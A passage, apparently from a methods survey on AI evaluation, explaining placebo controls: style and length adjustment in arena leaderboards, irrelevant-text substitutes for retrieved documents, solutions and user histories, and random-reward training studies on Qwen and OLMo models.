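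The coefficient for length was 0.249, so between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. When the regression included only formatting, the coefficients were 0.056 for bold text and 0.111 for lists. Adding length to the regression reduced them to 0.019 and 0.031, so much of the apparent preference for formatting arose because formatted answers tended to be longer. After adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth.

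Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, applied the same method to Arena-Hard-Auto, where a language model is the judge. They also gave Llama-3.1-70B different style instructions, which tests whether the adjustment removes an advantage they had created on purpose.

| Instruction | Score without adjustment | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
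| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use markdown formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Avoid markdown formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

The adjustment removed the 9-point gain from more detail, as Li and colleagues intended. The markdown result is more troubling, because the instruction to use markdown raised the unadjusted score by only 0.4 points, but after adjustment the model scored 6.8 points lower than with no instruction. Perhaps the instruction made the content worse and the formatting raised the unadjusted score enough to offset the loss. Otherwise, the regression subtracted more for formatting than the formatting had added.

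Any feature missing from the regression can still affect a model's rating. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of the regression that adds emoji counts and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, because newer models had become more emotionally expressive. Arena (formerly LMArena) cautions that positive sentiment may also be correlated with better answers.

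### Bold text in a French arena

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the most detailed recent analysis of this kind. It analyzes about 137,000 votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It measures each answer as it stood when the user voted, and adds properties of the language, such as readability and vocabulary variety, to the regression.

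The estimated effect of bold text depended on what else the regression included. When bold was the only style feature, a one-standard-deviation increase in it was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning. The figure was 19.0% when the regression also included headers, lists, code blocks and emoji. Zilinskas and colleagues then compared two regressions on the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. The estimated increase in odds from bold was 20.4% when the regression covered only formatting and 11.0% (interval 8.8% to 13.6%) when it also covered length and language. Both regressions used the same votes, so a change of sample can't explain the drop.

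These figures may not measure the effect of making text bold, because longer answers contain more bold text and more lists, and the regression has to divide their shared association with winning among these features. The association with bold text also varied with the number of user messages. In the full regression, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after a single user message but only 3.1% higher odds after several. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that people may rely less on visual cues once they have seen more of each model, but this is a hypothesis, since users chose whether to continue.

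The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether the new order was closer to the models' real abilities by comparing the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. The table shows rank correlations for the three benchmarks with the most models in common, and for the only one on which the full adjustment did better than the raw ranking.

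| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many benchmarks combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but every interval for the change includes zero. The study therefore gives no evidence that adjustment brings the ranking closer to capability, and it doesn't establish that adjustment makes the ranking worse. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly better than the raw one with four versions of the LMArena ranking, which also depends on votes, but those intervals include zero too.

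On the live French leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. These changes look like improvements, but neither model was among those matched to the Epoch index, so the main comparison can't test whether they were right. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

### When longer answers are better answers

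Zilinskas and colleagues also found that models with higher raw ratings tended to format more heavily (a correlation of 0.60). This could be because formatting wins votes regardless of content, or because better models organize their answers better. In the second case, adjusting for formatting removes some of their real advantage.

The same objection applies to length. If training teaches a model to add two correct recommendations to its kidney-stone advice, the answer becomes both better and longer. An adjustment that estimates how the answers would compare at equal length treats some of this improvement as an artefact. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants a comparison at equal length, which an evaluator of medical advice may not want.

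Lin's examination study shows that a correlation between length and score can be misleading evidence of length bias. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of the six judges. But the study's two groups of answer sheets had nearly equal average scores despite very different lengths. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about 230 characters per answer and averaged 0.868, while Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 520 and averaged 0.875. The highest and lowest average scores, 0.934 and 0.790, both belonged to the short sheets.

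Lin concludes that length is a proxy for completeness. On a given question, an answer that meets more of the criteria tends to be longer and better, but wordiness alone doesn't raise the score. An evaluator who estimated the effect of length within questions and used it to adjust the two models' scores would penalize Sonnet 5 for length even though its answers were barely longer than the other model's.

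The comparison between models doesn't rule out a length bias. Sonnet 5's answers may have been worse in content, with a length bias making up the difference, and no human marked them to check. The judges also had detailed rubrics, usually with an official answer, so length could affect their scores less than it could in an open vote. Still, the study shows that even a correlation of 0.7 within questions is weak evidence of bias.

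A correlation near zero is equally hard to interpret. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that length and score on HealthBench correlate at no more than 0.08 in either direction for every training method it tested. This figure pools different questions, so a strong positive correlation within each question could be cancelled out if hard questions lead models to write long answers that still miss many criteria. The methods' average lengths also ranged only from 1,157 to 1,700 characters, so the result is weak evidence about a model that learns to write three times as much.

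### Choosing between adjustment and a placebo

An evaluator can adjust a score only for artefacts they have thought of and can measure. Length is easy to count, but a confident tone or a habit of restating the question is harder to measure. The evaluator also has to assume that the relationship between length and score in the existing answers applies to the change that training caused. If nearly every answer got longer after training, few pairs of equal length are available to check this assumption, and the result depends on the shape of the regression curve.

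A placebo check can detect artefacts nobody has named, because anything that raises scores on mismatched criteria will show up in the placebo gain. It is also less likely than length adjustment to penalise a complete answer, since extra correct advice about kidney stones should earn no points on an asthma rubric. However, the placebo score has to be about as sensitive to the artefact as the target score, or the evaluator needs a good estimate of k. The placebo gain also doesn't show which artefact caused it.

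The two methods work well together. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, the target score rose by 0.12 and the placebo score by 0.05. Suppose training also made the answers 100 words longer on average, and each extra word is associated with a target score 0.0010 higher. Ordinary length adjustment subtracts 0.10 and leaves a gain of 0.02.

Now suppose each extra word goes with only 0.0004 more points on the mismatched rubric. Completeness can't explain this smaller effect unless the two rubrics share some criteria. Length then accounts for 0.04 of the placebo gain, and the remaining 0.01 comes from an unmeasured artefact. The specific effect is 0.07 if k = 1, which means ordinary adjustment removed too much, and 0.02 if k = 2, the same as after ordinary adjustment.

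An experiment could provide better evidence than either calculation. Zilinskas and colleagues propose that arenas randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers, which would show directly how much bold text or headings change votes. Length is harder to vary this way because extra words usually add some content. Chen and colleagues dropped their lengthening edits for a similar reason.

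## Replacing relevant input with irrelevant input of the same form

Developers often credit a higher score to text they added to the prompt, such as a retrieved document, a page of notes or a user's past messages. The content may have helped, but the added length or the changed layout can also move the score by itself. An evaluator can separate the effect of the content from the effects of length and layout by replacing the relevant text with irrelevant text of the same form. This check leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike checks that put the placebo into the training data or the rewards.

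### Three arms

The model answers every question under three conditions, or arms:

- **No addition:** the question alone.
- **Real addition:** the question with the relevant text.
- **Placebo addition:** the question with irrelevant text of the same length and format.

For a question about kidney stones, the real addition might be a page on kidney stones from a medical handbook, and the placebo a page on asthma from the same handbook. Suppose the model gets 50% of questions right with no addition, 62% with the relevant page and 55% with the irrelevant one. The relevant page adds 12 points. The irrelevant page adds 5, which come from having an extra page in the prompt, so the other 7 are the estimated value of the relevant content.

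Let f be the effect of adding any text of this form, and c the value of the relevant content. Then:

- real − no addition = f + c
- placebo − no addition = f
- real − placebo = c

All three arms use the same questions and scoring, so the evaluator doesn't have to compare changes on two scales, which was the main difficulty with mismatched rubrics. The evaluator still has to assume that the asthma page has the same side effects as the kidney-stone page.

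The instructions, answer format and reply-length limit should also be the same in every arm. A simple way to choose the placebo is a derangement, which gives each question the text from another question, called the donor. As with mismatched rubrics, the difference between the real and placebo arms needs its own confidence interval.

### Vocabulary notes for a small French model

In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) trained a small language model with 125 million parameters on about 92 million words of French, then tested it on English questions. When they put a list of French–English word pairs before each question, scores on three tasks rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. The model appeared to be using the word pairs to understand the English.

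They then ran two placebos. One was a list of the same number of word pairs, chosen at random and unrelated to the question. The other was a list of tautologies, which paired each English word with itself, so it contained no translations. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, while RTE and MNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another.

| Notes before the question | BoolQ | RTE | MNLI | Average | Change from no notes |
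|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 54.0% | 32.2% | 43.8% | |
| Relevant word pairs | 49.2% | 54.0% | 35.2% | 46.1% | +2.3 |
| Unrelated word pairs | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.2% | 46.4% | +2.6 |
| Tautologies | 48.2% | 54.0% | 34.0% | 45.4% | +1.6 |

Unrelated notes helped as much as relevant ones, so the estimated value of the notes' content is −0.3 points. Most of the original gain came from the answer template, which was English for questions without notes and French for questions with them. With the same template in every arm, only about 2 of the original 5 to 9 points remained.

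Wasserman and Beauchemin conclude that the gain is no evidence of vocabulary transfer, which seems right. But the result doesn't show whether vocabulary notes could help a better model. Guessing would score about 50% on BoolQ and RTE, which have two possible answers, and about 33% on MNLI, which has three. This model scored close to that on all three tasks, so it may have been unable to use even good notes. A positive control, such as notes that state the answer, would have shown whether it could use any notes. Differences of a point or less between the lists may also be noise.

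### Irrelevant documents in SkillCenter

Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on much stronger models in *SkillCenter*. They built a library of 216,938 short guidance documents, called skills, for AI agents to search while they work. To find out when such documents help, they gave four models programming and data-processing tasks that a script could mark as passed or failed. They compared the effect of adding the three documents returned by a keyword search of the titles with that of adding a placebo, a fixed set of three irrelevant documents matched in length.

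The net change in the table is the number of tasks a model passed only with the documents minus the number it passed only without them.

| Model | Tasks | Pass rate with no documents | Net change, retrieved documents | Net change, irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 454 | 96% | +1 | +1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,979 | 87% | −77 | −57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 499 | 93% | −9 | −7 |
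| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 93% | −4 | 0 |

Retrieved documents never did better than irrelevant ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, retrieved documents caused a loss of 77 tasks (about 4 points), which is clearly more than noise, and irrelevant documents caused a loss of 57. Most of the harm therefore probably came from having extra text in the prompt, and little from bad advice.

Any two of the three arms would have been misleading without the third. Comparing only retrieved and irrelevant documents would have shown roughly no difference, and a developer might have concluded that the library was useless but harmless. Comparing only retrieved documents and no documents would have shown the harm, but the developer might then have spent weeks looking for errors in the documents.

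The models could already do most of these tasks, so good advice could not improve their scores much. Sha and colleagues therefore wrote 260 small tasks that nobody could solve without a particular document. Each depended on an arbitrary rule, such as an invented checksum, that only the document explained. Every model scored 0% when given no documents, irrelevant documents or retrieved documents. The four models scored between 72% and 100% when given the right document.

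They repeated this with 18 tasks that required details from real documents in the library, such as the dose of a reagent in a particular study. The right document raised scores from 0% to between 61% and 78%, and irrelevant ones again left them at 0%. Keyword search also scored 0% because it matched only titles and returned guides on other subjects.

These probes are good positive controls because they show that the models read the documents and use them when needed. The flat result on ordinary tasks therefore isn't caused by models ignoring added text. The placebo's 0% is less informative, because the score was already at its floor and extra text can't help a model guess an arbitrary checksum rule. Only the ordinary tasks can show the effect of extra text. This placebo also wouldn't detect a document that raised scores by revealing an undisclosed grading rule.

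### Shuffled, masked and donor text

An irrelevant document is only one possible replacement. *The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) examines a system that looks up concepts in a large collection of definitions and adds the matching passages to the prompt. O'Hare changed the added text in several ways to find out which part of it mattered. Qwen3.8-27B answered 57 questions with each version of the text, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 5 against reference answers.

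| Added text | Gain over no text | True text minus this text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| True text for the question | +0.81 | |
| Shuffled: the same sentences in random order | +0.75 | +0.02 (−0.21 to 0.25) |
| Masked: main concept names replaced with placeholders | +0.75 | 0.00 (−0.23 to 0.23) |
| Donor: the text for another question | +0.63 | +0.15 (−0.13 to 0.45) |
| Fluent noise: random sections from the collection | +0.60 | +0.17 (−0.08 to 0.45) |

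The two columns don't subtract exactly, because each comparison uses only the questions with a usable answer in both arms.

As placebos, the shuffled and masked texts test narrower claims than the donor text does. Shuffling whole sentences keeps every fact, so it tests only whether the order of the sentences matters. Masking removes the names of the main concepts but keeps what the passage says about them, and since the question usually names its subject, the model may be able to infer the missing names. If the model needs only the facts, it should do about as well with either version as with the true text, and it did.

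The donor text and fluent noise test whether the model needs the facts in the right passage. Both produced most of the gain that the true text did. Perhaps any passage from the collection leads the model to answer in the collection's vocabulary, and the judge scores those answers higher because many reference answers came from the same collection. The experiment can't confirm that explanation.

The comparison of true and donor text also doesn't show that the right passage adds nothing, because the interval for the difference extends to 0.45, more than half of the total gain. The difference was +0.61 on the 24 most specialized questions and −0.20 on the other 33. Neither figure is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and O'Hare treats the split as a hypothesis to test in a larger study.

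The no-text answers came from an earlier run with a lower limit on reply length, so the gains in the first column combine the effect of added text with the effect of a higher limit. The comparisons between kinds of added text don't have this problem because those arms all had the same limit.

### When the placebo lowers the score

So far we have assumed that the irrelevant text has the same side effects as the relevant text, but it may also have effects of its own. Here, an active placebo is one whose irrelevant content itself changes the score.

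*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) studies aggregation, in which a model reads several attempted solutions to a problem and then writes its own answer. Supporters hope that even wrong solutions contain useful steps. Qwen3-4B worked on 60 competition mathematics problems. In one arm it read four candidate solutions before answering, and in the no-addition arm it solved each problem without seeing any.

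When at least two of the four candidates were correct, the model got 88.7% right, compared with 59.7% when it solved from scratch. When all four were wrong, it got 15.5% right, compared with 27.7% from scratch. Reading only wrong answers therefore lowered its accuracy, though the 15.5% on its own might appear to show that the model had combined their good parts.

For the placebo, Farmanfarmaian replaced the four wrong candidates with solutions to other problems, matched for length. Accuracy was 16.4 points lower than in a fresh solve (interval 9.1 to 24.1). Of the 192 wrong answers in this arm, 104 matched the final answer of one of the off-topic solutions. Answers to unrelated competition problems should rarely match, so the model probably copied many of the matching answers from the prompt.

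Wrong solutions to the same problem lowered accuracy by about 12 points compared with adding nothing, but accuracy was still 4.5 points higher with them than with this placebo (interval −1.8 to 11.8). Without the no-addition arm, an evaluator might report that the wrong solutions probably contain something useful.

To include this in the formula, let a be the effect of the irrelevant content itself:

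- placebo − no addition = f + a
- real − placebo = c − a

Real minus placebo overstates the value of the relevant content if the irrelevant content does harm (a is negative), and understates it if the irrelevant content helps, for instance because the donor text contains part of the answer. Comparing the real addition with the no-addition arm measures its total effect, f + c, which doesn't depend on the placebo. A user deciding whether to add the text needs this figure, since the alternative is to add nothing. The no-addition arm doesn't isolate a, because the placebo's 16.4-point loss could come from the length of the prompt (f), the copied answers (a), or both.

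Another placebo could separate f from a by keeping the off-topic solutions but removing their final answers. Farmanfarmaian ran a similar test with wrong solutions to the same problem, after moving each final answer into a separate field. Hiding these answers didn't measurably improve accuracy (−0.5 points, interval −5.0 to 3.6), though the answers could still appear earlier in the text. Replacing them with other wrong values made the model 6.8 points more likely to give those values. Displayed answers therefore influence some replies, but it isn't clear how much of the accuracy loss they cause.

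The model may also do less work of its own when it has solutions to read. Its replies averaged 1,737 tokens when it was given four wrong solutions to the same problem, compared with 8,310 when it worked from scratch.

As a positive control, the study used constructed problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each supplied by a different wrong candidate. The model got 76.7% of these right with the candidates and none without them. So it can combine information from wrong solutions in at least this simple case, and a complete inability to do so doesn't explain the loss on real problems. The size of that loss is uncertain because the study used one small model and the two arms differed on only about 20 problems.

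### Swapping one user's history for another's

The choice of replacement input matters most in personalization, where a system receives a user's history so that it can adapt to that person. A common test gives the system someone else's history and treats the fall in accuracy as evidence that the system uses personal information. But a random stranger has usually read or written about different topics, so the fall may come from the change of topic rather than the change of person.

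Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tightened the match in stages. Their system sorted news articles into 15 categories, using up to six earlier articles from the same user. A small trained component compressed the history and passed it to a language model whose own weights stayed fixed. After training the system on users' own histories, the researchers changed only the history it received:

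- A random user's history came from a derangement of the 323 users.
- A similar user's history came from the derangement that made the paired histories as similar as possible overall.
- A composite was an artificial history, built from several other users' articles so that its text resembled the user's own as closely as possible.
- A category-matched composite also had the same news category as the original in each position.

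The comparison with no history used a separate model trained without histories. The accuracies are averages over three training runs.

| History supplied | Accuracy | Points below own history | Difference from a model trained without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 79.4% | | +2.3 |
| Category-matched composite | 78.4% | 0.9 | +1.4 |
| Composite | 78.2% | 1.2 | +1.1 |
| Similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 | −1.3 |
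| Random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 | −7.9 |

A user's own history appears to add 10.1 points when compared with the random donor, but only 0.9 when compared with the category-matched composite. The interval for the 0.9 is 0.1 to 1.8 by one method and −0.3 to 2.1 by another that allows more for having only three training runs, so the true value may be zero.

The random user's history is an active placebo, since it leaves the system 7.9 points worse than a model with no history. This harm makes up nearly four-fifths of the 10.1-point gap. The actual gain from a user's own history is only 2.3 points, and a composite of other people's articles provides more than half of that.

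Several results suggest that the system mainly uses the history to learn which categories are likely. When Romanova and colleagues supplied only the six category names and no article text, the gap between a user's own history and a random user's was 8.7 points, or 86% of the full gap. For articles whose correct category appeared in the user's own history but not in a similar user's, the user's own history scored 9.6 points higher. When the category appeared only in the similar user's history, that history scored 4.6 points higher.

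A broken answer format can't explain the differences. In every condition, more than 99% of the replies were exact category names.

### Users the system has not met

Almost all of these users had appeared in the training data. The system might therefore have learned particular people's habits during training and used the history mainly to recognize each user. To test this, Romanova and colleagues trained on half of the users at a time and tested on both halves.

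| Donor | Own history's advantage, users seen in training | Own history's advantage, new users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user | 11.0 points | 7.9 points |
| Similar user | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Category-matched composite | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For new users, the random swap still gives a gap of nearly 8 points, which a developer could easily present as strong personalization. With every closer donor, the gap may be zero. The result doesn't prove that the system learns nothing about new people, because the intervals also allow a benefit of a point or two and these models had fewer users to learn from.

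In another experiment, the researchers trained the system with each user's history permanently replaced by a similar user's. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as the 79.4% with the users' own histories. When they then gave this system the users' own histories, which were now the unfamiliar ones, accuracy fell to 76.1%. A wrong-user test can therefore partly measure whether a history is the one the system trained with, regardless of whose it is.

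### Choosing the arm with no addition

The arm with no added input can also be an unfair baseline. When Romanova and colleagues blanked out the history in a system trained to expect one, accuracy was 4.8 points lower than with the user's own history. But the system with the user's history was only 2.3 points more accurate than a model trained from the start without histories. The other 2.5 points came from removing input the system had learned to rely on. If a system was trained with the added input, the fair comparison is with a model that had the same chance to learn the task without that input.

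Romanova and colleagues tried running the swapped histories through the model trained without any histories, as a negative control in which nothing should change. They had to stop because none of the model's replies was a valid category once they switched on the history input, which it had never used.

In a small test on movie tagging, by contrast, a random user's history raised accuracy for new users almost as much as their own did. Accuracy was 50.0% with their own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 50.3% with a composite, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history blanked out. The random history thus gave nearly all of the 4.9-point gain, as unrelated word pairs did for the French model. The test had only one training run. It also had no model trained without histories, so part of the gain may again reflect the effect of blanking out an input the system expected.

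### How close the donor should be

Subtracting the placebo result from the real result cancels the effect of every feature the two texts share. The evaluator should therefore decide which feature the claim is about and choose a placebo text that matches the real text in every other way.

| The donor matches the real text in | Real minus placebo then reflects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length and layout | Topic, style and facts together | Off-topic text does harm of its own |
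| Length, layout and source | Topic and facts | Harm from the wrong topic |
| Length, layout, source and topic | Specific facts, or the person | The donor contains part of the answer |

To test whether a search tool finds the right document, an evaluator should replace that document with another from the same library that has the same length and format. If the claim is that a system knows an individual, the replacement should come from another person and cover the same topics. Otherwise, the individual's own data could give better results only because of its topics, and data from anyone with the same interests would work as well.

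A placebo input can match the real one too closely. In the news task, the categories in a user's history are a strong clue to the category of the next article, so a category-matched composite keeps part of what made the real history useful. If the developer claims only that the system learns which topics a person tends to cover, the composite still contains the information the system is supposed to use, and the 0.9-point difference underestimates the benefit of the real history. If the developer claims that the system learns more about the person than those topics, the composite is a fair test. Even then, it may reflect some of the user's other preferences, since its articles come from people who write about similar things.

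Donors can also contain the answer by accident. Farmanfarmaian removed off-topic solutions whose final answer happened to be correct for the problem being tested. O'Hare chose donor passages that shared none of the question's main concepts, yet they contained 29% of the names on a rough list of what each answer would need, compared with 86% for the true passages. Only 13 of the 56 donor passages contained none of these names.

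If the value of the content is proportional to the share of names present, we can roughly correct for leakage. The donor text then carries about a third (0.29/0.86) of the true text's value, so the difference between them measures only the other two-thirds. Dividing by two-thirds raises the estimate from 0.15 to about 0.23, and the upper end of its interval from 0.45 to about 0.68. The corrected estimate is still far below the total gain of 0.81, so leakage probably isn't the main reason the donor text did so well.

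However, assuming proportionality may understate how much useful information the placebo retains. When Romanova and colleagues replaced only one or two of a user's six articles, accuracy changed by at most about half a point, whichever kind of donor they used, so a history that was two-thirds intact kept nearly its full benefit. If the same is true of O'Hare's passages, a donor with a third of the names could provide much more than a third of the value.

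A better solution is to search every donor text for the answer, including synonyms and paraphrases, before the test and replace any that contain it. When the topic makes some overlap unavoidable, the evaluator can use several donors that vary in their similarity to the real text, as Romanova and colleagues did, and report how much of the answer each one contains. A difference that stays about the same from the least similar donor to the most similar is unlikely to come from an off-topic placebo or a leaked answer. If the difference shrinks from 10.1 points to 0.9, the evaluator should report both figures and say what each donor had in common with the real text.

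## Training with random rewards or mismatched data

Further training can improve a model for reasons that have little to do with the content of the feedback in the training data, such as correct answers or error reports. The model may settle on one style of solution, for example, or learn to put its final answer where the scoring program looks for it. Developers usually credit the improvement to the feedback's content, but replacing text in the prompt can't show whether that is the cause.

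A training placebo measures the effect of these other changes. The evaluator trains a second copy of the model with the same optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), amount of data, number of steps and answer format, but breaks the link between each task and its feedback. As with irrelevant text in a prompt, the real model's lead over the placebo model measures how much the content of the training added.

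### Breaking the link

In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those whose final answer matches the answer key and 0 to the rest.

The simplest placebo replaces the checking program with a coin toss. Many of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which makes each solution more or less likely by comparing its reward with those of the other solutions to the same problem:

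- push on a solution = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If four solutions earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the pushes are +1, +1, −1 and −1. When a coin toss sets the rewards, each solution is equally likely to be pushed up or down, so its average push is zero whether or not it is correct. Having mostly correct solutions doesn't help a good model, because most of the solutions pushed down are then correct too.

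Assigning rewards by coin toss also changes how often the model earns a reward. To avoid this, the evaluator can shuffle the real rewards among the solutions to the same problem, which preserves the average and spread of the rewards for that problem. The shuffled rewards still carry a little information, because a problem that the model always or never solves provides no training signal with either real or shuffled rewards.

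When the training data consists of examples instead of rewards, the evaluator can shuffle the feedback so that each task gets another task's feedback (a derangement). Some of the feedback may still fit its new task. If half the programs in a dataset fail with one kind of error and half with another, about half will still be paired with feedback about the right kind of error.

### Random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

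Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known training placebo in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and varied only the reward rule. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain after 150 steps (points) | Gain after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 28.8 | 29.1 |
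| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| A coin toss | 15.6 | 21.4 |

After 300 steps, the coin-toss reward had produced almost three-quarters as much gain as rewarding correct answers. It worked more slowly than the other rewards, and at 150 steps it had produced only about half as much gain. Evaluators should therefore train both arms for the same number of steps and report the comparison at more than one point in training.

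Of the four substitutes for correct answers, only the coin toss removes all information about correctness. Rewarding wrong answers may be a weaker test because many of them are close to the right ones, as Shao and colleagues suggest, and because the model has to state a readable final answer to earn the reward.

The gain did not depend on a reward probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7 gave similar improvements at different speeds. With a probability of zero, the model did not change, as expected, because equal rewards produce no training signal.

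Llama 3 and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and the OLMo2 models improved significantly only with informative rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods, one that rewards the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the others. Training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points, only 4.6 more than random rewards did.

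The gain also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose problems postdate the training data of every model in the study, rewarding anything other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 4.5 points is little more than one extra problem. Rewarding correct answers still worked clearly better.

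### What the model had learned

Shao and colleagues traced much of the MATH-500 gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model includes Python code in its solution that it cannot run. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65.0% of its answers. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

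To test whether the habit caused the gain, they made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." The sentence raised its score by 15.0 points but lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo2 models. They also trained the model with rewards given only to answers that avoided Python. The reward for a boxed answer then no longer raised its score, but the reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500, so code reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

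Correct rewards also increased the use of code at first, but it then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Correct rewards therefore seem to have worked partly through a different mechanism, which means that two arms can reach similar scores in different ways.

### Why noise can raise a score

Rewards assigned by coin toss produce pushes that average zero, so something else must give the training a direction. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can raise a word's probability. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.10 can rise only to 0.12. A word at 0.90 could rise to 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never affects it. Clipping therefore removes some of the upward pushes on unlikely words but not on likely ones, and the model drifts towards what it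 already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes Python code.

Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, but the runs varied widely and some improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated an upper limit on the bias from clipping and concluded that this bias is too small to teach the model anything useful. They argue that clipping makes the model's answers less varied but not necessarily better. The two findings may be compatible, because if clipping concentrates a model on its existing habits, the score should rise when those habits are good and stay flat or fall when they are bad.

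A rival explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during its original training and random rewards help it recall the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward programs, reports that Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 from partial problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The small gains on AIME 2025 also fit this explanation.

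Contamination probably contributes to the 21.4-point gain, but it can't explain every gain from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also kept its accuracy when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model that only recalled answers could not do. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories, so its use of code may depend on familiar wording.

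Chen, Li and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the model's strength. A strong model writes fewer wrong solutions, so random rewards go to fewer mistakes. This explains why random rewards do little harm to a strong model better than it explains why they help.

The gain may also have looked large because the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that an irrelevant prompt raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4% (apparently percentage points) without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did.

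A low starting score would inflate the gains in both arms, but it would not affect the difference between them. Training with correct rewards beat training with random ones by 7.7 points on MATH-500, whatever the untrained model's true score was.

### The same random rewards on two models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these explanations on OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The researchers compared a copy from the end of pre-training, which uses mostly web text, with one from slightly later, when training had moved to more selective, task-focused data. Each copy wrote a set of solutions to artificially generated arithmetic problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to the solutions, then trained both copies on each set with the same rewards, running each combination of copy and set 16 times.

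| Solutions written by | Copy trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from either set of solutions. The number of rewarded mistakes was the same for both copies, so the explanation based on model strength can't account for this difference, though it may explain why the later copy's solutions were better training material. Contamination can't fully explain the gains, since the problems were newly generated. Mao and colleagues also found a similar ordering of OLMo copies when they trained them on worked examples with the numbers hidden. That method doesn't use GRPO, so the result counts against clipping as a complete explanation.

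The average gains are much smaller than the gains in the best runs. When the later copy trained on the earlier copy's solutions, one run rose by 66.5 points, but the average across 16 runs was 4.5, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. An evaluator who trained each arm once could easily have found no effect or a huge one.

Mao and colleagues use random rewards to measure "reachability", the highest expected performance that a given kind of training can draw out of a model. Because expected performance is an average over runs, the average results fit this definition better than the best runs do. Choosing the best run also requires the answer key, which reintroduces the information that the random rewards removed.

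### Training on random tokens

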